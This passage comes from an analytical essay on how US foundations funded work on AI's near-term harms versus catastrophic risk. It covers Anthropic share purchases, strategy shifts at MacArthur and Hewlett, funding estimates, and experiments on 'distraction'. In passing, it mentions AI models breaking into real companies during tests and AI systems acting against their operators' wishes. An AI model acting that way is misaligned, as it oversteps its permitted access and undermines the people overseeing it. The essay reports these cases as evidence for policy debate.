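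Other grantees were also drawing closer to the safety movement. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the AFL-CIO institute and the Economic Security Project, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. A foundation that wanted to work on catastrophic risk in 2017 would have needed new grantees, but by 2026 Omidyar Network could have approached the subject through organizations it already funded.

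### The purchase of Anthropic shares

In March 2024 Omidyar Network, Ford and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought shares in Anthropic, a company started by people close to the donors whose priorities Ford had not shared. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 out of concern about AI safety. One of them was Dario Amodei, whose views Karnofsky had relied on in 2016.

The idea came from Kubzansky. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that after the crisis at OpenAI, he called someone he knew at Anthropic and asked whether the company would like an investor who cared about its mission. He was too late for that funding round, but soon heard that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares. He called Walker and nearly a dozen other heads of foundations. Some could not get approval in time, and a couple withdrew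 because their staff doubted that such a rich company needed them.

Ford put in $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million to buy Anthropic shares from FTX's estate. They bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each, less than 1 percent of an $884 million sale. Omidyar Network (2024) reports just under 50,000 shares, which matches its own part of the purchase at that price. The money went to the estate rather than to Anthropic, so it did not pay for any safety research.

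The buyers did talk about safety. Omidyar Network praised Anthropic's "transparency, accountability, and safety" and hoped that investors who shared the company's mission would help protect its priorities. It also liked Anthropic's governance, in which a trust meant to represent humanity's long-term benefit oversees some board seats. Roy Swan, who ran Ford's mission investments, admired Anthropic's staff for putting safety ahead of speed to market, and thought the company's origins fit well with Ford's technology program. ImpactAlpha was a friendly outlet for these explanations. It disclosed that Ford was an investor and that both foundations had sponsored its projects.

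Anthropic was founded on worries about advanced AI, but after the foundations invested in it, Kubzansky's main request was that workers have "a seat at the table" when companies deploy AI. He imagined a guide to good practice that Anthropic could give its customers. The foundations had no special agreement that let them enforce this request, although they were prepared to sell their stakes if the company failed to live up to its values.

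The purchase is poor evidence that the foundations' framing changed, though it does strongly suggest that Ford and Omidyar Network were comfortable with people who worried about catastrophe. It also gave both of them a financial interest in the AI industry. Omidyar Network still went on to endorse binding state laws, but some AI companies also backed one of those laws, S.B. 53, so supporting it did not require much independence from the industry.

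### Ford's continued focus on rights

Ford changed less than the others. Its only grant known to mention long-term dangers dates from November 2023, the month of the joint pledge. The Ford Foundation grant record *Institute for Advanced Study* lists $200,000 for an AI policy working group at the Princeton research institute to develop ways of dealing with "near- and long-term harms". Ford did not specify the long-term harms, which could include lasting unemployment as easily as a disaster. The stated purpose was to meet public expectations of safety and respect for human and civil rights.

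The grant was for $200,000, and a few months later Ford spent $5 million on Anthropic shares. The two amounts aren't really comparable, since Ford could expect to get its investment back. Still, Ford's best-known contact with the AI safety movement came from its investment staff rather than from the program that funds AI policy.

Ford's technology program did not noticeably change under new leadership. Walker, who had committed Ford to fighting inequality, left in 2025, and the legal scholar Heather Gerken succeeded him. When Humanity AI announced its grants the following May, McGlinchey was still running the program and still wanted to "embed fundamental rights" in how people design, deploy and govern technology. Ford kept its framing through a change of president and a large advance in AI, as we would expect if the framing came from its mission. But McGlinchey has run the program for so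 long that it is hard to separate the mission's influence from McGlinchey's own.

### MacArthur's turn to evaluation

MacArthur's first known response to warnings of catastrophe was suspicion. In *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, published early in 2024, Sears counted these warnings among the "ideological positions" surrounding AI. He pointed out that some of the people warning of existential risk were eagerly building the technology and hoped to profit from it. That is a fair reason to distrust a company's motives, but the company could still be right, and the objection doesn't apply to academic researchers with nothing to sell.

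Sears still wanted to fund some new work, namely research on generative AI, stronger policy advocacy, and projects where geopolitics, AI and global governance meet. The program's next strategy, a five-year plan he announced with program officer Leah Castleberry, included the last of these. The announcement is undated, but it refers to MacArthur's commitment to Humanity AI, so it cannot be earlier than October 2025.

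MacArthur now aimed to strengthen "democratic oversight and innovation in the governance of AI", whereas the June 2022 strategy had aimed at equity and justice. It would do this through evaluations, which assess a system's performance and risks, and audits, which check a system against a standard or law. Sears and Castleberry wanted AI to be accurate, trustworthy, safe, rights-respecting and secure. This restored safety, which had been on Sears's list in 2017 but was gone by 2022.

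An evaluation can test whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, so the new strategy had more room for catastrophic risk than the old one. But MacArthur described the work mostly in terms of health care, education and finance, and the exploratory grants on national security and geopolitics were separate from the main program. Other exploratory grants were for linguistic diversity.

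The foundations also remained suspicious of companies. Sears and Castleberry complained that technology leaders alternate between presenting AI as a cure for everything and as a threat to humanity's future, and urged readers to consider those leaders' motives "through the lens of power". The MacArthur Foundation also kept the language of its 2022 strategy almost word for word, describing "old stories about power" beneath new technology. In this view, companies gain influence partly by warning of catastrophe, so stronger warnings from a company may only make MacArthur more suspicious.

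Politics might explain some of the new vocabulary, including the retreat from the word "equity." In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for possible targets of investigation over diversity programs, including foundations with at least $500 million in assets. A foundation that large had a good reason to talk about democratic oversight instead. But MacArthur still said that AI can worsen inequities and still wanted its benefits shared more equitably. Politics probably doesn't explain the interest in security, because Sears had announced the work on geopolitics a year before Trump's order.

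New leadership does not explain the change either, since Palfrey and Sears were in their jobs before and after it. Sears and Castleberry said that when the program wrote its first strategy in 2020, the people doing this work did not think of themselves as a field, but that they had since come to. MacArthur could therefore move from building a field to asking the people in it for particular results.

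In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced its first grants to support Humanity AI, totaling $10 million. They included $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for New America, partly for work on AI and geopolitics, so up to 30 percent of the money went to security and geopolitics. MacArthur had supported AI Now since 2017 for work on bias, labor and rights. It funded an existing grantee to work in a new field rather than looking for specialists in catastrophic risk, although its exit from nuclear work had left some experienced security experts in need of a funder.

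### Hewlett's return to security

Hewlett took no part in either joint commitment. On July 16, 2026, it announced its own Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, worth $100 million over five years. That is $20 million a year, somewhat more than the Cyber Initiative's average of about $16 million. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) set three priorities: protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats, reducing security risks from fast-moving technologies, and helping governments develop rules for those technologies. Work on the second priority was to begin with biotechnology and quantum computing.

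Much of this falls within catastrophic risk, because an AI-assisted attack on power grids, water systems and hospitals could kill a great many people, as could a pathogen designed with AI's help. Hewlett's president, Amber Miller, spoke of protecting people from "bad actors who would misuse" new technologies. Hewlett did not mention AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them, the danger that had most worried the first funders of AI safety.

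Hewlett also said it would fund "empirically grounded work focused on near-term, creative solutions". Here "near-term" describes the solutions rather than the dangers, as it did in the Initiative's "near-term arenas". A near-term solution can address a distant danger, as a stockpile of medical supplies does for a pandemic that may be decades away. The requirement that work be empirically grounded is probably more restrictive, because it favors problems that researchers can already measure over theories about systems that do not exist.

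Hewlett's exploratory grants from February 2026 fit that preference. It gave $2.5 million to the Vanderbilt University Institute of National Security for a platform for researchers to observe and measure AI-driven influence operations (Vanderbilt University, 2026). This work, led by a retired general, is close to the Initiative's earlier interest in information quality. Another grant went to the Tech Futures Lab at Stanford's Hoover Institution, to develop indicators of future risks. Amy Zegart, the political scientist whose lab it is, said that "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture" too often drive discussion of technology's risks, but did not specify whose fears she meant. The lab's indicators could be useful to people worried about losing control of AI.

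Stronger evidence may well have encouraged Hewlett, since by 2026 it was much easier to show that AI could help attackers. But Hewlett made its February grants before the year's most alarming demonstrations, and it had already paid CSET in 2019 to study AI accidents. Miller became president in 2024, so new leadership is another possible cause. Eli Sugarman, who ran the new initiative, had directed the Cyber Initiative. For Hewlett, AI-enabled attacks were the next problem in a field it knew, and Sugarman did not have to persuade anyone that security was a proper subject for the foundation, whereas a program officer at Ford would have had to.

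Hewlett planned another $10 million in exploratory grants for the rest of 2026, so its staff would decide on some of them after AI models had broken into real companies during tests. Hewlett is not known to have funded research on how people might lose control of such systems. A grant for that research would be much better evidence that events can change a foundation's framing than another grant on hackers or disinformation.

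## What the choice achieved and what it left unfunded

Advocates the foundations supported helped change several laws and company practices, although it is often hard to tell how much the grants contributed. Research on catastrophic risk got money from other donors, but there were so few of them that the field was exposed to their mistakes.

### San Francisco's ban on face surveillance

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Advocates clearly influenced the law. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 organizations in the coalition behind it. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, helped draft it, according to Fortune (2019). Its sponsor, Aaron Peskin, credited the coalition on the day of the vote, as Biometric Update's *San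 Francisco passes ban on police and city use* reports.

The foundations' part in it is much less clear. The MacArthur Foundation gave one coalition member, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, $900,000 for general operations over three years from 2016, but there is no record of how much of it went to San Francisco. MacArthur also supported the national ACLU's technology project and paid for a meeting at which national and state staff discussed AI. The Ford Foundation gave the same project $600,000, but that grant ended in 2015. Ford approved $2.3 million in general support for the ACLU in March 2020, ten months after the vote. None of the four large foundations is known to have paid for the California campaign itself.

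The law might also have passed without any of this money. San Francisco was already reviewing its surveillance technology because in 2009 a license-plate reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen and the police pulled her over. She sued, and the city paid about £400,000 to settle, according to Police Professional's *Police in San Francisco banned from using facial recognition technology*. Fortune found little local opposition to the ban, and six other places in Northern California had recently tightened their own rules on surveillance.

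The ban has also achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 such laws and found gaps. San Francisco police asked other forces at least five times to run searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. In March 2024 the city's voters passed a measure that lets police use drones equipped with facial recognition (SFist, *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out*, 2024). This July the city's supervisors were due to consider weakening oversight of surveillance technology (Bultman, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, 2026). The title of a November report by Sturm (2026), *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding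 It*, describes the overall direction.

### Facebook's advertisements and European transparency rules

The ACLU's 2018 complaint about Facebook's job advertisements is a stronger example of a grantee getting results, because the company gave way within six months. The ACLU deserves only part of the credit, since journalists and fair-housing groups had also been pressing Facebook over its advertising tools. The foundations deserve still less credit. MacArthur made 17 grants to the ACLU between 1987 and 2022, totaling $17.4 million, and an organization with such long-standing support would probably have brought the case without any one of those grants.

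Many groups working on AI in Europe relied heavily on three funders, including Luminate, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The fund pools money from foundations and passes it to such groups. Its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* says the fund's grantees fought for and won the right to see what is behind the AI systems that control public services. This is the weakest of the three cases because the claim comes from a funder describing its own grantees while announcing new money, and many other people were trying to influence European law on AI at the same time.

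Some grants paid for evidence that others could use. MacArthur gave Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology nearly $1 million between 2017 and 2022. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Georgetown University Law Center, Center on Privacy and Technology*, this included $34,000 for a report on a federal plan to scan the faces of air passengers leaving the country. Such a report can matter a great deal to later campaigns, but it does not change policy by itself.

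These results look similar to those of the Initiative, where about a quarter of grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Foundation money helped sustain organizations that won such changes. They would plausibly have won fewer without it, though nobody has shown how many fewer.

### How much each side spent

No one seems to have published an annual total for philanthropic spending on AI's near-term harms between 2017 and 2022. In the foundations' own records, the Initiative's $27 million and grants by MacArthur, Ford and Hewlett to AI Now, the Partnership on AI, Data & Society and two university centers on race and privacy add up to about $35 million over six years, or just under $6 million a year. The true figure must be higher, because this leaves out many other donors and the rest of Ford's technology program.

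Estimates of funding for work on catastrophic risk are better, because a few donors with public grant lists supplied most of the money. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at about $336 million since 2017, an average of $48 million a year if that total runs to the end of 2023. McAleese counts research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, such as existential risk, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

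| Estimate | Period | Amount per year | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending by groups explicitly working on existential risk from AI, including companies |
| AI Impacts, forecast | 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a very loose guess |
| McAleese | 2024 | $111.2 million | Funding for research on risks from advanced AI, excluding companies' own safety teams |
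| Minimum from foundation records | 2017–2022 | About $6 million | The Initiative and grants to five organizations |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $100 million | Promised money for democracy, education, culture, labor and security |

These figures are not comparable. AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent it, McAleese mostly counted grants when donors made them, and Humanity AI's figure is a promise. The ten foundations that pledged more than $200 million in 2023 did not specify a period, so their pledge cannot go in the table. Business Journal Daily's *Foundations Seek to Advance AI for Good, Protect Against Threats*, a reprinted article from August 2023, says donors had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI. It also gives no period or full list, but its examples include $30 million from Knight for an institute at Georgetown.

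The safety figures also have problems. A reader of McAleese's article projected $189 million for 2024, 70 percent more than McAleese found once the data were in. Donors fund each other, so the same dollar can be counted twice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a more recent digest, warns of this in its own tables. McAleese estimates that AI companies spend another $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

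Still, the figures are good enough to cast doubt on the idea that catastrophic risk received less money than near-term harms. Adding Ford's entire technology budget and its catalyst fund to the minimum for near-term harms would bring that total to roughly $37 million a year. This is still less than Open Philanthropy's average, even though much of Ford's money had nothing to do with AI. If the reports of "hundreds of millions" are right, the two areas may have received about the same amount. The large foundations' absence probably limited the range of donors interested in catastrophic risk more than it limited the amount of money.

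### A field with few funders

In 2024 Open Philanthropy supplied 57 percent of the money in McAleese's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supplied another 12 percent. Applicants had even fewer funders to choose from before 2023. Tallinn's fund began making grants only in 2019 and had given about $23 million to AI safety by the end of 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, was only partly a separate source, because about 40 percent of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy.

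Research on how to govern very powerful AI was especially thin. In February 2017, AI Impacts could name only one large center for AI strategy, the Future of Humanity Institute together with a research center it helped run. Total spending on AI safety had doubled the previous year, but budgets for strategy had grown by only about 20 percent. AI Impacts warned that this could leave policymakers without guidance on the long term. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy quickly increased its policy grants, and officials and journalists suddenly wanted advice from a small number of experts. Such experts take years to train, so money that arrived in 2023 could not make up for the shortage right away.

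A field with one or two main donors can lose much of its income at once. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. An organization that also had support from MacArthur or Ford would have had more time to recover.

Concentrated funding can also narrow the range of research. If Open Philanthropy's staff misjudged an approach, the approach's supporters had few other funders to apply to. Campos and Schiff point out that some lines of safety research involve no more than a few dozen people, so a donor's mistake could end one before anyone learned whether it worked. They also say the field's early leaders treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, which left little room for public campaigning. Ford and MacArthur had decades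 of experience with the kind of organizing the field lacked.

Independence from AI companies is another concern. Campos and Schiff describe close social ties between the companies' leaders and the people trying to make AI safe, and argue that these ties may discourage donors from funding work hostile to the industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Even so, a group that wanted to campaign for strict limits on OpenAI would have had to ask one of OpenAI's donors for support or find one of the few other funders.

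In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund complained that policymakers would take the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development as the view of civil society, although the institute got most of its money from Elon Musk's foundation. The fund had a stake in this, since its own grantees wanted to be heard. But its complaint also supports broader funding of work on catastrophic risk. If the Ford Foundation had funded a group in this area, policymakers could have heard similar warnings from people with no connection to Musk.

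More donors would not have solved all of the field's problems. With a single main funder, the field could train researchers, hold conferences and start new organizations without years of negotiation among foundations. A large foundation with no technical staff might have backed weak projects, or followed Open Philanthropy's recommendations, which would have added money without making funding decisions more independent.

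Groups working on near-term harms could be just as dependent. Two-thirds of the European fund's grantees also received money from at least one of its partner foundations, and they relied most on the Open Society Foundations, the Bosch foundation and Luminate. Several worried that these funders were reconsidering their priorities, and many said they would have to cut back or stop their AI work without another grant. The survey was voluntary and the fund that ran it was looking for more donors, but the answers are believable. A MacArthur program manager told the fund that American foundations had made one big push into the subject around 2017 and another after the racial justice protests of 2020, with hardly any new funders since. Large foundations can lose interest in a field too, as MacArthur did with nuclear work.

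### Whether the two kinds of work compete

The two groups of donors drew on different fortunes, so Ford did not have less to spend when Open Philanthropy spent more. Within a foundation with a fixed budget, though, spending $1 million on one subject leaves $1 million less for others. The European AI & Society Fund found that some foundations resisted funding any work on AI because they thought it would take money from their existing causes.

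The public argument has mostly been about attention. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both. The editorial's advice makes sense only if concern about one danger reduces concern about the other, which researchers can test.

In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a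 control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

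| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

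The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. In the first experiment, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, the opposite of distraction. The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

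This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and it is not direct evidence about grants. People can worry about two problems at once, but a program officer who spends $1 million on one cannot spend the same money on the other, and a legislator's staff may have time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

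Other versions of the distraction argument are also hard to prove. One is that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that the investment need not have distracted anyone. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

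### The case for a shared agenda

Some scholars thought the division was a mistake well before ChatGPT. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge's two centers on AI and existential risk, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the connections between near-term and long-term concerns deserved more attention. Cave's center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was an Initiative grantee, so the Initiative could have heard this argument from someone it already funded.

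A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several disagreements. Their alternative, as Campos and Schiff summarize it, classifies work by which AI capabilities it concerns, whether the effects are current or future, how certain they are, and how extreme. Research on an AI-assisted cyberattack might concern present capabilities and an extreme but uncertain effect. Hewlett's grants to CSET are much easier to describe this way than as work on near-term or long-term risk.

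*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems may worsen other existential risks through their effects on society and politics. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might respond badly to a pandemic. If so, some of the Initiative's spending on information quality unintentionally helped reduce catastrophic risk. But the paper describes possible mechanisms without estimating their size, and is presented as only a first step. A donor worried about pandemics would probably still do better to fund vaccines.

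Kubzansky makes the most practical argument in a 2024 essay, writing that people focused on existential risk and people focused on immediate harms both want guardrails and public oversight, "albeit for different reasons". Both would benefit from regulators who understand the technology and can find out what companies are doing, but their quarrel delays the laws that would create such regulators. Kubzansky was in a position to act on this argument, although Omidyar Network's own grants, which began the previous year, put immediate harms first. MacArthur's present strategy rests on a similar hope. Sears and Castleberry, in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI*, argue that nobody can govern AI effectively without shared ways to evaluate and audit it.

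### Hiring software and dangerous capabilities

A shared regulator would still need different tests for different dangers. If an employer's software selects 30 of every 100 men who apply for an interview but only 20 of every 100 women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is generally a sign of possible discrimination. An auditor can find this by comparing past applicants' records. If the employer cannot justify the difference, it can change the software, and rejected applicants can sue under existing law.

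A regulator that wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has to test the model before its release, with help from people who understand pathogens, and cannot safely publish everything it learns. Even safeguards that block 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests may be inadequate, because one answer may be enough to help. The right response may be to block the release entirely, which requires much greater power than ordering an employer to fix its software. A civil-rights lawyer who could lead an investigation of the employer's software would be of limited use in this one.

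The two goals can also conflict. Kubzansky praises open-source AI as a way to encourage collaboration and competition. Open models also help people who study discrimination, because outside researchers can test them for bias without the company's permission. But if a developer discovers after release that its model helps people make weapons, it cannot take back the copies. A funder that supports open models to make bias easier to study may therefore increase the risk of weapons misuse.

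Kubzansky is right that the two camps need some of the same institutions, but foundations that built them would still have had to choose between the camps. A foundation that paid for audits of hiring software in 2018 would have helped create a profession of auditors and perhaps a public expectation of testing, but it would not have produced many people who could judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

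### AlgorithmWatch's objection

Some people on the near-term side still reject a shared agenda. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, set out its position in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are real and that the two kinds of research could in theory inform each other. But they think cooperation breaks down when safety advocates include future generations in their expected-value calculations, because violations of people's rights today then count for little. They argue that the two perspectives therefore remain "structurally at odds" because "one framework is designed to override the other".

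This is a strong objection to one way of reasoning about catastrophic risk, but it is weaker against someone who counts only people alive today and still finds the danger large enough to act on. Loi and colleagues also complain that estimates of the risk are only opinions collected from experts. That was fair in 2025, but AI models have since broken into real computer systems during tests, which gives researchers more evidence.

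They also argue that companies like to discuss superintelligence because it does not threaten their profits, although strict limits on advanced AI plainly would threaten them. Their evidence that companies neglect immediate harms is also thin, since it comes partly from job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025.

In a note on those advertisements, Loi and colleagues make an exception for testing whether the two companies' models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They say both companies "appropriately prioritize" this testing, and they call such measures justified. Such testing is a central part of the work on catastrophic risk, and AlgorithmWatch can support it without accepting any claims about future generations or superintelligence. A foundation with the same commitment to rights could have paid independent researchers to develop these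 tests.
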